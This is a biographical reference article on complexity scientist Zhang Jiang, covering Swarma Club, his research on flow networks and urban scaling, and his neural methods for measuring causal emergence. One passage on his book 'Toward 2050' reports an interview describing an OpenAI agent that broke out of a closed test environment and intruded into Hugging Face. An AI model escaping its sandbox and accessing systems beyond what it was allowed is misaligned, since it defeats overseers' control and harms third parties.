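# Zhang Jiang: complex-systems scientist and founder of Swarma Club

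## Education, university posts and current roles

Zhang Jiang (张江, "Jiang Zhang" on his English papers) is a professor at the School of Systems Science of Beijing Normal University and the founder of Swarma Club (集智俱乐部), a Chinese community for complexity science and artificial intelligence. He studies networks and how cities, organisms and websites change as they grow. Since 2022, he has also worked on measuring emergence. He has written about complexity and AI for general readers.

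### What complexity science studies

Order in a group often arises without anyone in charge. A simulated flock of birds, for example, will wheel and hold together if each bird stays close to its neighbours, avoids hitting them and matches their course. In *現代科學中的非中心化思維* ("Decentralised thinking in modern science"), Li Jianhui (李建会, 2004) asks whether this kind of order needs a leader, and compares the common assumption that the bird in front leads the flock with similar assumptions about ant trails and a city's supplies.

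A flock is a small example of a complex system, which has many interacting parts and overall behaviour that is hard to work out from those parts. Brains, cities and food webs are other examples. Zhang's examples on the *Publications* page of his website include living organisms and online communities.

Emergence occurs when a whole has properties or regularities that its single parts lack. A flock, for example, has a shape and density that no single bird has. Even within Zhang's circle, people disagree about how much more the word should mean. Swarma Club's *因果涌现读书会启动*, which announces a reading group he helped start, reserves the word for large-scale properties or laws that cannot be reduced to the small scale. Its example is an insect that moves as if it controlled its molecules, although they collide blindly. The flock arguably fails that test, since the simulation produces it from rules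 for individual birds. In introducing their survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, Yuan, Lü and colleagues require only that the large-scale property not come from the individuals' properties alone. The flock easily meets this condition because its shape depends on how the birds interact. This weaker sense is enough for Zhang's measurements, which compute the large-scale description from the small-scale one.

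Those measurements rely on two further ideas. A Markov chain is a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its present state. Suppose that in any given minute a flock is feeding, flying north or flying south, and that its chances for the next minute are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Now | Next: feeding | Next: flying north | Next: flying south |
|---|---|---|---|
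| Feeding | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Flying north | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Flying south | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

This table is the chain's transition matrix. Each row adds up to 1, and what the flock did an hour ago makes no difference once its present state is known.

Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed (micro) description with a simpler (macro) one, for example by grouping many states into one. Here we can merge the two directions into a single state, "flying". The flock then lands with probability 0.2 and stays up with probability 0.8, whichever way it was heading, so the two-state description is also a Markov chain. If southbound flocks landed with probability 0.4 instead, the merger would fail, because the chance of landing would depend on direction, which the macro description leaves out. Much of Zhang's recent work is about finding groupings that keep what matters, and about whether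 the simpler description can describe cause and effect better than the detailed one.

### Career

Zhang earned his bachelor's degree (1996–2000) and doctorate (2000–2006) at Beijing Jiaotong University. His profile at Beijing Normal University lists neither the subject of his doctorate nor his supervisor. He started Swarma Club in 2003, while he was a doctoral student.

Zhang was a postdoctoral researcher at the Academy of Mathematics and Systems Science, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, from April 2006 to April 2008. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists him in its complex systems research centre and records a Xu Guozhi postdoctoral fellowship at the Institute of Systems Science in 2006. In June 2008 he became a lecturer (translated as "assistant professor" in the CV) in the School of Management at Beijing Normal University. He became an associate professor in the university's School of Systems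 Science in July 2012 and a professor there in July 2017.

As a postdoc, Zhang visited the University of Michigan's Center for the Study of Complex Systems in July and August 2007, the first research visit abroad listed on his CV. He later visited Fribourg University in Switzerland (September to October 2011) and Arizona State University (December 2014 to February 2015). He has also been to the Santa Fe Institute several times since October 2010.

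The Santa Fe Institute is a research centre in New Mexico devoted to complex systems. Tao Ruyi (陶如意), a co-author of Zhang's, explains in an account of its summer school that the institute dates from the 1980s and has no departments. According to the institute's *Parallax Spring 2021*, the economist Kenneth Arrow and the physicist Philip Anderson brought economists and scientists together at an early meeting there to discuss the economy as an evolving complex system.

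The National Natural Science Foundation of China gave Zhang 210,000 yuan for work on food webs (2011–2013) and 610,000 yuan for work on how collective attention moves around the web (2017–2020). The largest grant on his CV is one million yuan from the robot maker UBTech, between December 2016 and June 2017, for an elementary-school textbook to go with its robots.

In 2008, the year he joined Beijing Normal University, Zhang won a first-class award in its teaching contest for young faculty. His postgraduate courses include artificial intelligence, systems science and recent progress in systems theory. He has taught undergraduates Matlab (a programming language for numerical work), computer modelling and simulation, macroeconomics, and a course called "Thinking in complexity".

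The university still listed him as a professor in January 2026, and in June his own site gave the School of Systems Science as his address. He sits on the editorial boards of the *Journal of Social Computing* and *National Science Review*. *National Science Review* published one of his group's main papers on emergence in 2024, but it is unclear whether he was on the board then, because the university profile does not date his membership. The profile also names him as a founder of Swarma Club, Swarma Campus and Swarma Research, the non-profit research centre that grew out of the club.

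## Swarma Club and his public writing on AI, from 2003

Swarma Club began in 2003 as a website that Zhang built. Its Chinese name means something like "club for pooling intelligence". Members began meeting in person about five years later. The club's wiki once listed 2007 as the founding year, but its editors later changed this to 2003, the year the club now uses in its announcements.

### From a website to a research centre

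The club's reading groups, each on one research topic, began in 2008. In 2013 one of them took up deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and the weather-forecasting start-up Colorful Cloud (彩云) followed in 2014. In a 2025 reading-group announcement, *大模型时代下的Agent建模与仿真* ("Agent modelling and simulation in the age of large models"), the club credits the 2013 group with the company's weather app. The club and the company still had ties in 2021, when Yuan Mingli (苑明理), a programmer at Colorful Cloud, helped to organise another of the club's reading groups.

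The club became a volunteer organisation in 2015. At the end of 2016 it launched Swarma AI Campus (集智学园), or Swarma Campus, a start-up that teaches complexity science and AI. Swarma Research came next and was approved as a non-profit by the civil affairs bureau of Beijing's Mentougou district. Zhang chairs Swarma Research, which now operates the club. He has also been a special adviser to the research institute of the internet company Tencent and the strategy institute of the telecoms company Huawei.

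### How the club works

The club has a council, headed by a president, and gives some members the title of "Swarma scientist" (集智科学家). A candidate needs two recommenders, and a single member can block the appointment. Holders don't need a university post in complexity science. Qiu Weiyi (仇玮祎), for example, has a doctorate in molecular genetics and spent years developing antibody drugs against tumours.

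Reading groups are far more open. Each lasts two or three months and usually meets online once a week, with one or two members presenting papers and the rest discussing them. For a twelve-session group in 2021, Swarma Club charged a deposit of 299 yuan, partly to filter out non-specialists. Participants could get it back by giving a talk of about an hour, after a trial run, or by writing enough entries for the club's online encyclopaedia. They could also earn a bonus by producing a research paper or a detailed plan for a new product that passed the club's review. The paper's author had to finish a draft within two months of the last session and thank the club when the paper came out in a recognised journal.

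By 2025 the deposit had become a fee, which people earn back in points through correcting subtitles, summarising papers and similar jobs. Organisers and speakers come under the same scheme and get no extra pay. Under a rule that has hardly changed, the club removes people who persist in loose, off-topic philosophical talk and refunds the part of the course they miss. The rule applied even to the 2021 group on the nature of life and consciousness, which had three philosophers among its eight organisers.

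In 2015 a reading group studied "collective attention flow", the way many people's attention moves around the internet, which Zhang also researched. The group produced *Toward 2050* (走近2050), a crowdsourced book about attention and AI that Posts and Telecom Press published in June 2016.

Credit is harder to assign for papers. Swarma Research had 13 papers in international journals when Yuan and colleagues introduced their survey of causal emergence to Chinese readers. The club says most of these papers grew out of reading groups. Some of the researchers might have written their papers anyway, and a scheme that rewards people for thanking the club tends to make its influence look large.

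The club had run reading groups on more than 40 topics by November 2021 and more than 50 by July 2025. It says that a 2020 group on causal science grew into China's largest community in that field. By 7 January 2026, its account on NetEase, a Chinese web portal, had posted 5,591 articles and had 4,661 followers. These figures cover only one site and are a poor guide to the club's membership.

### Teaching materials

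Zhang and the club have also written for people who want to build models themselves. Their textbook on NetLogo, a programming environment for agent-based simulations, appeared in November 2021. In these simulations, the programmer writes rules for individual agents, lets them interact, and watches what happens to the population.

Wealth is one of the book's subjects, and a standard classroom exercise (not necessarily the book's version) shows how the method works. A hundred agents start with the same number of coins. At every step, each agent who has a coin gives one to another agent picked at random. The rules favor no agent, yet after many steps a few agents hold a great deal and many hold little. The exercise shows that unequal outcomes can arise from equal starting points, which is hard to see from the rule alone, but it does not prove that real inequality arises this way.

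According to *Publications*, readers of the NetLogo book learn to build an artificial economy, an artificial ecosystem and a world of artificial life. The examples include predators and prey and the spread of a virus. Readers pick up the mathematics along the way, including differential equations and probability.

UBTech paid for the robotics textbook for younger pupils, a project that started at about the same time as Swarma Campus. The finished textbook does not appear among the books on Zhang's homepage.

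### Feeding attention to machines

Zhang was writing about machines for a Chinese audience before these books. Around 2011 he and a club member who uses the name 东方和尚 ("Eastern monk") worked on part of *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which the mathematician John von Neumann left unfinished. Swarma Club credits the translation to 东方和尚 and the commentary to Zhang.

Von Neumann's problem was how a machine could build a copy of itself. If the machine works from a complete plan of itself, the plan seems to need a plan of the plan inside it, and so on without end. His solution was to use the plan twice. The machine first follows the plan to build a new machine, then copies the plan without interpreting it and puts the copy into the new machine. The club returned to the idea in its 2021 reading group, whose organisers thought that life and consciousness might share this kind of self-referential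 structure.

The club's first popular book, *科学的极致* (roughly "The summit of science"), is a general introduction to AI published in 2015. Zhang's homepage gives the date as August 2008, which cannot be right, because the description beside it mentions *Transcendence*, a film from 2014. Dozens of enthusiasts contributed to the book, covering the history of AI and its applications, with background from brain science, psychology and the social sciences. They also discuss whether a machine able to defeat humanity could ever exist.

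*Toward 2050* answers that worry more definitely, predicting that humans and machines will live in harmony and evolve together. The book appeared three months after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one, which many people took as a sign that machines would conquer us.

In this argument, attention links the two sides. People will spend more and more of their time in virtual worlds because they want the experiences there. While inside, they will willingly give the machines their attention, which the machines will use to improve. Human computation, one of the book's subjects, shows how this might work. A computer gives people small tasks that it cannot do itself. Someone who labels pictures as part of a game has fun while producing examples from which a program can learn to recognise pictures. Better programs can then make better games, which attract more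 players.

The book also introduces economic terms of its own. One is 意本家, which changes the first character of the Chinese word for "capitalist" so that it refers to attention instead of money. Others are "attention currency" and "automated entrepreneurship". The terms suggest that attention could be gathered and spent much as capital is. The book is the club's joint work, and Zhang lists it among his own books under the club's name, so its ideas are not necessarily all his personal forecasts.

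The claim that human input would drive machine progress seems to have held up well for chatbots. The model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, first learned from an enormous amount of text written by people. OpenAI then used human feedback as part of its training, in which people compared the model's answers and further training pushed it towards the kind they preferred.

"Willingly" is more doubtful, because most of the people who wrote that text were writing for each other and had no idea a machine would learn from it. The setting was also different, since a chatbot gets its feedback in ordinary text conversation and needs no virtual world.

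AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, is a worse problem for the book. DeepMind trained it in 2017 by having it play against itself, with no human games to learn from, and it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. Once people had built the system and given it the rules, it could improve at Go without anyone's attention. Where a computer can check the result itself, as it can in a game, the supply of human attention may matter much less than the book assumes.

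Harmony is the least certain part of the forecast. In *专访张宏江*, Cheng Cheng (程程, 2026) interviewed Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江) for the business news outlet Yicai. He is the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a different person from Zhang Jiang. In 2024 Zhang Hongjiang and other scientists had set out red lines for AI, including deception and seeking power, and he now feared that AI had crossed some of them. His example was an OpenAI agent that broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026 and intruded into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He was most troubled that nobody had designed the agent to do harm.

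That example is directly relevant to *Toward 2050*, though one incident does not refute its forecast. Even if machines depend on people's attention to improve, they may not do what people want, because a system can learn from human feedback and still cause damage that no one intended. Mutual dependence is a reason to hope for harmony, but the book needs a further argument to show that harmony will follow.

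### Large language models since 2023

Since 2023, the closest thing to a statement by Zhang on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, is a 2024 survey by Yuan and colleagues, on which he is the second of nine authors. The survey begins with puzzles about emergence: how the first living cell arose from colliding molecules, how neurons produce a sense of self, and how large language models suddenly show "emergent abilities".

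In AI research, the last phrase usually means abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. The survey puts this under the same heading as the emergence it discusses elsewhere, which compares a whole with its parts. The two ideas are slightly different, because an ability that appears suddenly as models grow need not be harder to explain from a model's parts than one that smaller models also have.

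Yuan and colleagues hope that a quantitative theory of emergence will help explain new abilities in large networks and help determine whether consciousness and free will could emerge in artificial systems. This is still a research programme. The tests they describe from Zhang's group used simulated systems and brain data, so it remains an open question whether the theory can explain new abilities in language models.

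Swarma Club ran a reading group called "AI by Complexity", which treated large models as complex systems and asked whether ideas from physics, neuroscience and network science could help design better ones. More than 100 people had joined by its first session. Its organisers included You Yizhuang (尤亦庄) of the University of California, San Diego, and three students from Zhang's school at Beijing Normal University. Zhang was not an organiser, so the group's programme is not evidence of his own views.

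He helped start the group on agent modelling that opened on 8 July 2025. His co-organisers were Gao Dehua (高德华) of Shandong Technology and Business University, Xue Xiao (薛霄) of Tianjin University, and Zeng Li (曾利), a doctoral student at the National University of Defense Technology. They planned about eight weekly sessions on what happens to agent-based models when a language model controls each agent.

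Each agent in the coin exercise can only follow one rule, but agents built on language models can have memories and personalities, and can bargain with each other in ordinary language. The organisers wanted to know what new social phenomena might emerge from such exchanges, and how the method could change research in fields from finance to military studies. Unlike the virtual worlds in *Toward 2050*, which humans enter, these are inhabited by models.

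Language models let agents converse realistically, but the modeller no longer knows every rule the agents follow. If a few agents end up with most of the coins, the cause may be how the agents interact or something the language model learned in training. The group's reading list has a section on checking models against evidence and includes a paper by Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson, who warn that language models can give a distorted and flattened picture of social groups when researchers use them in place of human participants.

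When Swarma Club announced the group, it mentioned safety once, suggesting that people who watch such agents compete and cooperate could learn to explain the agents' strategies and guard against safety and ethical risks. The announcement does not attribute this suggestion to Zhang. The club had already run a reading group on AI safety and alignment with Concordia AI (安远AI), a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, beginning in early 2024. It is unclear what role, if any, Zhang had in it, and searches found no statement by him on the risks of AI.

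## Research on networks, flows and scaling laws, from 2008

*Toward 2050* presents a scenario in which people feed their attention to machines. In his research, Zhang has measured attention as a flow, using a method that also works for energy passing through a food web. His main collaborator on this work was Lingfei Wu, who was at City University of Hong Kong when they began.

### Open flow networks

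An open flow network is a directed, weighted network. Its nodes might be species or websites, and each link's weight is the amount that flows along it. Two extra nodes represent the outside world, a source where flow enters and a sink where it leaves. At every other node, inflow must equal outflow. In *Allometry and Dissipation of Ecological Flow Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2013) make up any difference in the raw data by adding a link from the source or to the sink.

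Suppose 100 units enter node A from the source at each time step. A passes 60 to node B and loses 40 to the sink, and B loses all of its 60. Dividing each flow by the total leaving its node gives a matrix of flow shares, M. Between A and B it has one entry that isn't zero: 0.6, from A to B. M describes one step, M² describes two, and so on. Adding up all the steps gives the fundamental matrix, which counts direct and indirect flow together:

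U = I + M + M² + … = (I − M)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, which counts the starting node itself. A's row of U is (1, 0.6), and B's row is (0, 1).

To define a node's influence, Zhang and Wu imagine marking every particle that passes through it and counting the marked particles still in the network. For A the total is 100 × (1 + 0.6) = 160, and for B it is 60. These totals include the node's own flow, without which A's influence would be 60 and B's would be zero.

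If B sent half its flow back to A, this loop would raise A's traffic to about 143, although only 100 separate units had entered. To avoid counting the same units more than once, the general formula is C = G × (the sum of the node's row in U), where G is the flow reaching the node for the first time.

### Food webs

Zhang and Wu looked for a scaling law, Y = aX^b, relating a node's influence to its traffic. The best-known example of a scaling law in biology is Kleiber's law, under which a mammal's energy use grows as its body mass to the power 3/4. A mammal 16 times as heavy as another needs only 8 times the energy.

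Zhang and Wu studied 19 ecological networks, including Florida Bay, Lake Michigan and Chesapeake Bay. A species' influence grew in proportion to its traffic raised to a power between 0.83 and 1.05, usually just above 1. At 1.05, a species with ten times the traffic of another has about 11 times its influence. In 2003 Diego Garlaschelli and colleagues had reported an exponent of about 1.13 for food webs, but they had to cut links until each web became a tree, and they ignored how much energy each link carried. Zhang and Wu kept all the links and their weights.

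An exponent so close to 1 is weaker evidence of a biological law than the tight fit suggests. A species' influence includes the flow through the species itself, which pulls the exponent towards 1. Zhang and Wu also found similar scaling, with somewhat lower exponents, after they shuffled the real flows among the links or moved them to random links. The pattern disappeared when they randomised both the links and the sizes of the flows, so the sizes seem to matter more than who eats whom.

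Zhang and Wu had more success explaining why the exponent varies. In most of the networks, species with more traffic lose a smaller share of it to the environment, mainly through respiration, and so pass more on. When the researchers adjusted the flows so that these species lost more, the influence exponent fell. They could not explain why the exponents of real ecosystems cluster so near 1.

Besides grants for food webs and web attention, Zhang's CV lists two others for this line of research. A Beijing scheme for young teachers gave him 150,000 yuan to study how networks change as they grow (2014–2016), and Beijing Normal University funded a project on open flow networks (2015–2017).

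### Attention on the web

In a clickstream network, the flow is people moving from one page or site to another. For *The Decentralized Structure of Collective Attention on the Web* (2011), Wu and Zhang built three such networks, each covering roughly 1,000 leading websites. Influence grew as traffic to the power 0.92 to 0.96, so a site with ten times the traffic of another had eight or nine times its influence. Wu and Zhang took this as evidence that browsing favours small sites.

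"Decentralised" seems too strong a word for exponents this close to 1, since the big sites still have far more influence in absolute terms. The data were also incomplete, because the web-traffic company Alexa reported only the ten largest flows into and out of each site. The exponents barely changed when Wu and Zhang removed up to about 70% of the remaining links, which is reassuring, but deleting known links isn't a full substitute for adding the missing ones.

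*Leveraging the Flow of Collective Attention for Computational Communication Research* (2017) reports that Wu and Zhang had traced the web pattern to the arrangement of links rather than the sizes of flows. In the food webs, the sizes mattered more, so similar exponents can evidently have different causes.

Wu, Zhang and Min Zhao of the search company Baidu then studied discussion forums. *The Metabolism and Growth of Web Forums* (2013) used two months of browsing records from 30,000 forums on Baidu Tieba. They treated a forum as an organism, with visitors as its energy intake and page views as its body mass. On average, page views grew as the number of visitors to the power 1.06, so doubling the visitors meant about 4% more views per visitor. The exponent was above 1 in 82% of the forums, and they proposed it as a measure of how "sticky" a forum is. But they compared each forum's activity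 from hour to hour, so the exponent may reflect busy and quiet times of day more than long-term growth.

People were less likely to leave from popular threads. Wu and colleagues suspected this was because Tieba listed the most recently answered threads first, so readers reached the popular ones before they got tired. Forums that kept readers this way also tended to have higher growth exponents, which suggests that an hour of data could help predict how sticky a forum is. The mathematical argument for this link covers only forums where people are more likely to leave from popular threads, which were a minority in the study.

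In *The Hidden Geometry of Attention Diffusion* (2015), Cheng-Jun Wang of Nanjing University and Marco Janssen of Arizona State University worked with Wu and Zhang to explain why news loses attention as it ages. They used three million votes for 3,553 stories on the news-sharing site Digg to measure each story's "flow distance", the average number of steps a user takes from the source to reach it. Distance grew roughly as 6 × (age in days)^0.35, which puts a story about 6 steps away after one day and 13 after ten. Attention peaked about five steps from the source and then faded. Interest in politics faded fastest and interest in health lasted longest. The data recorded only votes, however, and people read many stories without voting on them.

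### Cities and companies

Cities also follow scaling laws, with economic output per person tending to be higher in larger cities and road length per person lower. Zhang wanted a mechanism that would produce both patterns. In *Scaling behaviours in the growth of networked systems and their geometric origins*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) added points at random positions on a plane. They kept a point only if it fell close enough to an existing one, then linked it to all its near neighbours. The number of links grew as the number of points to the power 4/3, whereas the exponent for interactions in real cities is about 1.17. The researchers matched the real figure by making new points less likely to be kept in crowded places. This added a parameter that can produce a wide range of exponents, so the better fit is less impressive than it looks.

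In *Simple spatial scaling rules behind complex cities* (2017), Ruiqi Li and Lei Dong, with Zhang, Xinran Wang, Wen-Xu Wang, Zengru Di and H. Eugene Stanley, made a more specific model. In the model, a city starts from one small community. New communities are more likely to appear where people already are, although empty land also has some attraction, and they survive only near existing ones. "Active population" is a mix of residents and workers, weighted by the time they spend in a place.

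Two further assumptions do much of the work:

- Road length per unit of area grows as the square root of population density.
- People interact along roads, so interactions per unit of area grow as density times road length, or density to the power 3/2.

In the model, when a city's radius doubles, its area grows fourfold and its density roughly doubles, so its population grows eightfold. Road length grows by a factor of 4 × √2, or about 5.7. Interactions, which stand for economic output, grow by a factor of 4 × 2^(3/2), or about 11.3. The exponents in the table follow from this arithmetic.

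| Quantity | Predicted exponent | Range in earlier data | Predicted growth when population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 2/3 | 0.56–1.04 | 1.59 times |
| Road length | 5/6 | 0.74–0.92 | 1.78 times |
| Economic output | 7/6 | 1.01–1.33 | 2.24 times |

All three predictions fall within the observed ranges, but the ranges are wide. The range for area is especially wide because researchers disagree about where a city ends.

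Li and colleagues also tested the model inside ten cities, using light at night as a stand-in for economic activity. They measured how quickly total road length grew with distance from the centre and used this to predict the growth exponent for total light. An exponent of 2 would mean light was spread evenly, and lower values mean it is concentrated in the centre. For London the prediction was 1.55 and the measured value 1.66. For Tokyo they were 1.43 and 1.73. The prediction was too low in every city except Beijing, so the model generally puts too much activity in the centre. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out rivers, hills and land-use policy.

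A broader objection is that one law may not suit all cities. Cebrat and Sobczyński (2016), in *Scaling Laws in City Growth*, used machine learning to sort cities into groups and found that trends within a group could differ from those in the whole set. Applying the general exponent to a particular kind of city could therefore mislead a planner.

Molinero and Thurner (2021), in *How the geometry of cities determines urban scaling laws*, defend the laws without answering this objection directly. They derive the exponents from geometry, particularly how roads and people fill space, which makes the laws less likely to be accidents of the data. But if geometry sets the exponents, cities with different shapes should have different ones, which is close to what Cebrat and Sobczyński found. The two positions are compatible if the laws describe an average across cities rather than a path each city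 must follow.

Zhang later studied companies with Tao Ruyi, Marcus Hamilton, and Christopher Kempes and Geoffrey West of the Santa Fe Institute. In *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (2021), Zhang, Kempes and colleagues used records from 31,553 companies in the United States and 3,160 in China. Net income rose in proportion to assets raised to the power of 0.85 in the United States and 0.83 in China, so larger companies earned less per dollar of assets.

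The growth theory starts from the accounting identity that a company's assets increase by its net income plus its new liabilities. Combining this with the scaling laws implies that assets grow as a power of the company's age, with an exponent of about 5.8 in the United States. The annual percentage increase therefore falls with age, from about 74% between the tenth and eleventh years to about 12% between the fiftieth and fifty-first, whereas under exponential growth it would stay constant.

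The simple power law fits Chinese companies less well because their liabilities grow faster than their assets, with an exponent of 1.09. The full equation, solved numerically, fits them better. It describes the typical company, but its predictions can be far off for individual ones, such as Apple, which grew much faster than predicted. The main analysis also covers only cases with positive net income, so it is a poor guide to companies in trouble.

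West had presented many of these ideas to general readers in his book *Scale*. Zhang's book, *规模法则* ("Scaling laws"), came out in July 2023 and covers cells, ecosystems, online communities, cities and companies. According to *Publications*, it reviews major findings in *Scale* and adds reasoning and technical details that West left out.

### Machine learning on networks

All this work starts with data on flows or sizes, but researchers can often see how the parts of a system behave but not how they are connected. Zhang's Beijing Normal University profile describes a line of research called automated modelling, which uses machine learning to work out from time series a system's hidden links and the rules by which it changes.

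Health officials may know how many people are ill in each of five towns every day, but not who travels between them. A program can guess the links between towns and the rule for infection, predict the next day's figures, and adjust both guesses to reduce the error. A graph neural network suits this task because it calculates each node's next state from the states of its neighbours. But the program can predict well and still infer the wrong links. For example, two towns that both catch the disease from an unrecorded third town can look as if they infect each other.

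Zhang has also used machine learning in statistical physics. He and three co-authors, Ying Tang, Jing Liu and Pan Zhang, published a paper in *Nature Communications* in 2024 on learning the behaviour of systems out of equilibrium.

A network whose structure is known can still be too large to analyse. In 2025 Zhang Zhang, Arsham Ghavasieh, Jiang Zhang and Manlio De Domenico published *Coarse-graining network flow through statistical physics and machine learning*, also in *Nature Communications*. Chen, Wang and colleagues explain in *Preserving spreading dynamics and information flow in complex network reduction* (2025) that the method uses a graph neural network to learn which nodes to group together. The training relies on the partition function, a quantity from statistical physics that here summarises how signals spread through the network. The method produces a smaller network that preserves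 the flow of information.

For example, if ten nodes each connect only to the same hub, with equally strong links, a signal that reaches any of them can only return to the hub. Merging the ten into one node therefore loses little information about how signals travel, provided the merged node keeps their combined weight.

Chen and colleagues propose a rival approach that deletes less important nodes and then thins out the remaining links. They cut some networks by more than 85% while preserving information flow and the simulated spread of disease. They describe their method as several orders of magnitude faster than existing coarse-graining. For example, they halved a power-grid network of about 5,000 nodes in 0.05 seconds, compared with 70 seconds for an older method based on diffusion. That comparison doesn't show how much faster it is than the method of Zhang and his co-authors. Deletion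 also has the drawback that deleted nodes disappear from the smaller network, whereas merged nodes still belong to a group.

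## Measuring emergence with machine learning, from 2022

Since 2022 Zhang has mostly worked on causal emergence, the possibility that a coarse description can capture cause and effect better than the detailed one it came from. This goes further than the usual aim of network reduction, which is to lose as little as possible. The idea and its name come from a 2013 paper by Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi.

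### Effective information

Hoel and his co-authors measured the strength of cause and effect with effective information (EI), which applies to Markov chains. If all the rows of a transition matrix are the same, knowing the present state tells us nothing about the next one. EI therefore measures how far the rows differ from their average. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD*, write it as:

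EI = (1/N) × Σ D(Pᵢ ‖ P̄)

N is the number of states, Pᵢ is row i and P̄ is the average row. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of each probability in the row times the base-2 logarithm of its ratio to the matching probability in the average row. EI is zero when all the rows are identical and reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when every state leads with certainty to a different next state.

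Zhang and Liu (2022), in *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence*, use a chain with eight states. The first seven move evenly among themselves, each with probability 1/7, and the eighth always stays put. Every entry in the average row is 1/8, so each of the first seven rows differs from it by log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits, and the last row by 3 bits. The mean is about 0.54 bits. Now group the first seven states into one. Both macro-states always stay where they are, and EI is 1 bit. (For the same grouping, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, print 0.55 instead of 0.54, which looks like a rounding slip.)

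A valid grouping can still fail this test. Merging the two flying states of the flock at the start of this reference gives a proper Markov chain but lowers EI from 0.59 to 0.40 bits.

EI treats all present states as equally likely, so that the result reflects the system's rules rather than how often it visits each state. *Flickering Emergences* describes this as a statistical approximation of an experiment. But grouping states changes what "equally likely" means. In the eight-state chain, the lone state has a weight of one eighth before grouping and one half afterwards. If it kept its original weight, the macro chain would have 0.54 bits of EI, the same as the detailed chain. In general, grouping cannot add information while the weights stay the same, so any gain must come from changing them.

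That partly supports the doubts the philosopher Joe Dewhurst published in 2021 about whether a rise in EI is either causal or emergent. One could reply that someone who can control only the macro-states would naturally try each equally often, but then the gain depends on which experiments we choose as well as on the system.

### The Neural Information Squeezer

To use EI in this way, a researcher needs a transition matrix and a grouping. Real data come with neither, and even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, according to Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*. Zhang devised the Neural Information Squeezer (NIS) to learn both the coarse-graining and the macro dynamics from data, and coded it with Kaiwei Liu of his school. It works in four steps:

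1. An invertible neural network turns the p numbers that describe the system into p new numbers, without losing any information.
2. A projection keeps q of these numbers as the macro-state and discards the rest.
3. A second network predicts the next macro-state.
4. A decoder fills the discarded places with random noise and runs the invertible network backwards to predict the detailed state.

The last step keeps the encoder from giving every state the same label. That would make the macro-state trivial to predict, but the decoder could not recover the details from it.

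In one test, two sensors measured the position and velocity of a spring with equal and opposite errors. Adding the readings cancels the errors, and NIS recovered the spring's true motion. Causal emergence was highest at two dimensions. NIS also correctly grouped the states of the eight-state chain, putting seven together and leaving one alone, without being given the grouping.

The researchers train NIS only to reduce prediction error, then calculate EI per dimension for each value of q and pick the q with the highest result. This does not maximise EI directly, because if two encoders of the same size predict equally well, nothing in the training favours the one with more EI. Putting EI into the training is difficult because EI requires equally likely macro-states, which are rare in real data.

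### How NIS+ maximises effective information

Mingzhe Yang, Zhipeng Wang, Kaiwei Liu, Bing Yuan and Zhang, all in Beijing, developed NIS+ with Yingqi Rong of Johns Hopkins University. NIS+ adds two things to NIS.

The first is a weight for each sample, which is larger when the sample's macro-state is rare. If one macro-state is ten times as common in the data as another, each of its samples counts a tenth as much. This imitates an experiment that tries all macro-states equally often.

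The second is a backward network that predicts the present macro-state from the next one. If it predicts well, the two states must share a lot of information, so reducing its error raises a lower bound on EI. The backward network is used only during training, to push the encoder towards macro-states with stronger links between present and future.

Yang and colleagues first tried NIS+ on a simulated epidemic. They made two noisy copies each of the healthy and infected shares of a population, and NIS+ had to recover the original dynamics from these four numbers. Over ten-step predictions, NIS and NIS+ both beat an ordinary neural network and a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it), even when the latter two also used reweighting and backward prediction. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from the invertible network. The better evidence for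 maximising EI is that NIS+ did best in a harder version of the test, where the training data left out all cases in which a third or less of the population was healthy.

The second simulation had 16 artificial birds, or "boids", in two groups that turned in different directions. Each bird had two coordinates for position and two for velocity, making 64 numbers in all. Causal emergence was highest with eight macro dimensions, the number needed to describe the position and velocity of two groups. NIS+ also predicted flights from unfamiliar starting positions better than NIS.

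Yang and colleagues then added noise in two ways. Random turns by the birds reduced causal emergence because they broke up the flocks. But errors in observing the birds increased it, until predictions became unreliable. This makes sense as engineering, because coarse-graining can average out measurement errors. But it is an odd property for a measure of emergence, since the same flock scores higher when we observe it less accurately.

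The third simulation, described in the preprint *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023), used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. NIS+ compressed two successive 18-by-18 grids, or 648 cells, into 36 numbers. It found causal emergence in all eight types of regular pattern tested, but not in random ones. Gliders, small shapes that move across the grid, scored lowest, partly because they were rare in the training data and NIS+ predicted them poorly. After training on examples with two gliders, it could predict a grid with three.

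### Brain scans

The only real data in the NIS+ paper are brain scans. Yang and colleagues used scans from 830 people watching the same film clip, 800 for training and 30 for testing. They used a standard brain atlas to reduce each scan from about 140,000 measurements to 100. Causal emergence was highest with a single macro dimension, which drew most heavily on visual areas. In a separate set of 50 people at rest, it was highest with seven dimensions.

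The score is EI *per dimension*, so a peak at one dimension does not mean that one number contains everything in the scan. With 27 dimensions, prediction errors on the test scans grew more slowly, but causal emergence was negative. Yang and colleagues suggest that the larger model was overfitting. This explanation is slightly awkward because overfitting normally makes predictions worse on new data, although the people in the test set had watched the same clip as everyone else.

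The brain atlas also has seven systems. The group looked for a one-to-one match between these systems and the seven dimensions but found none, so the shared number may be a coincidence.

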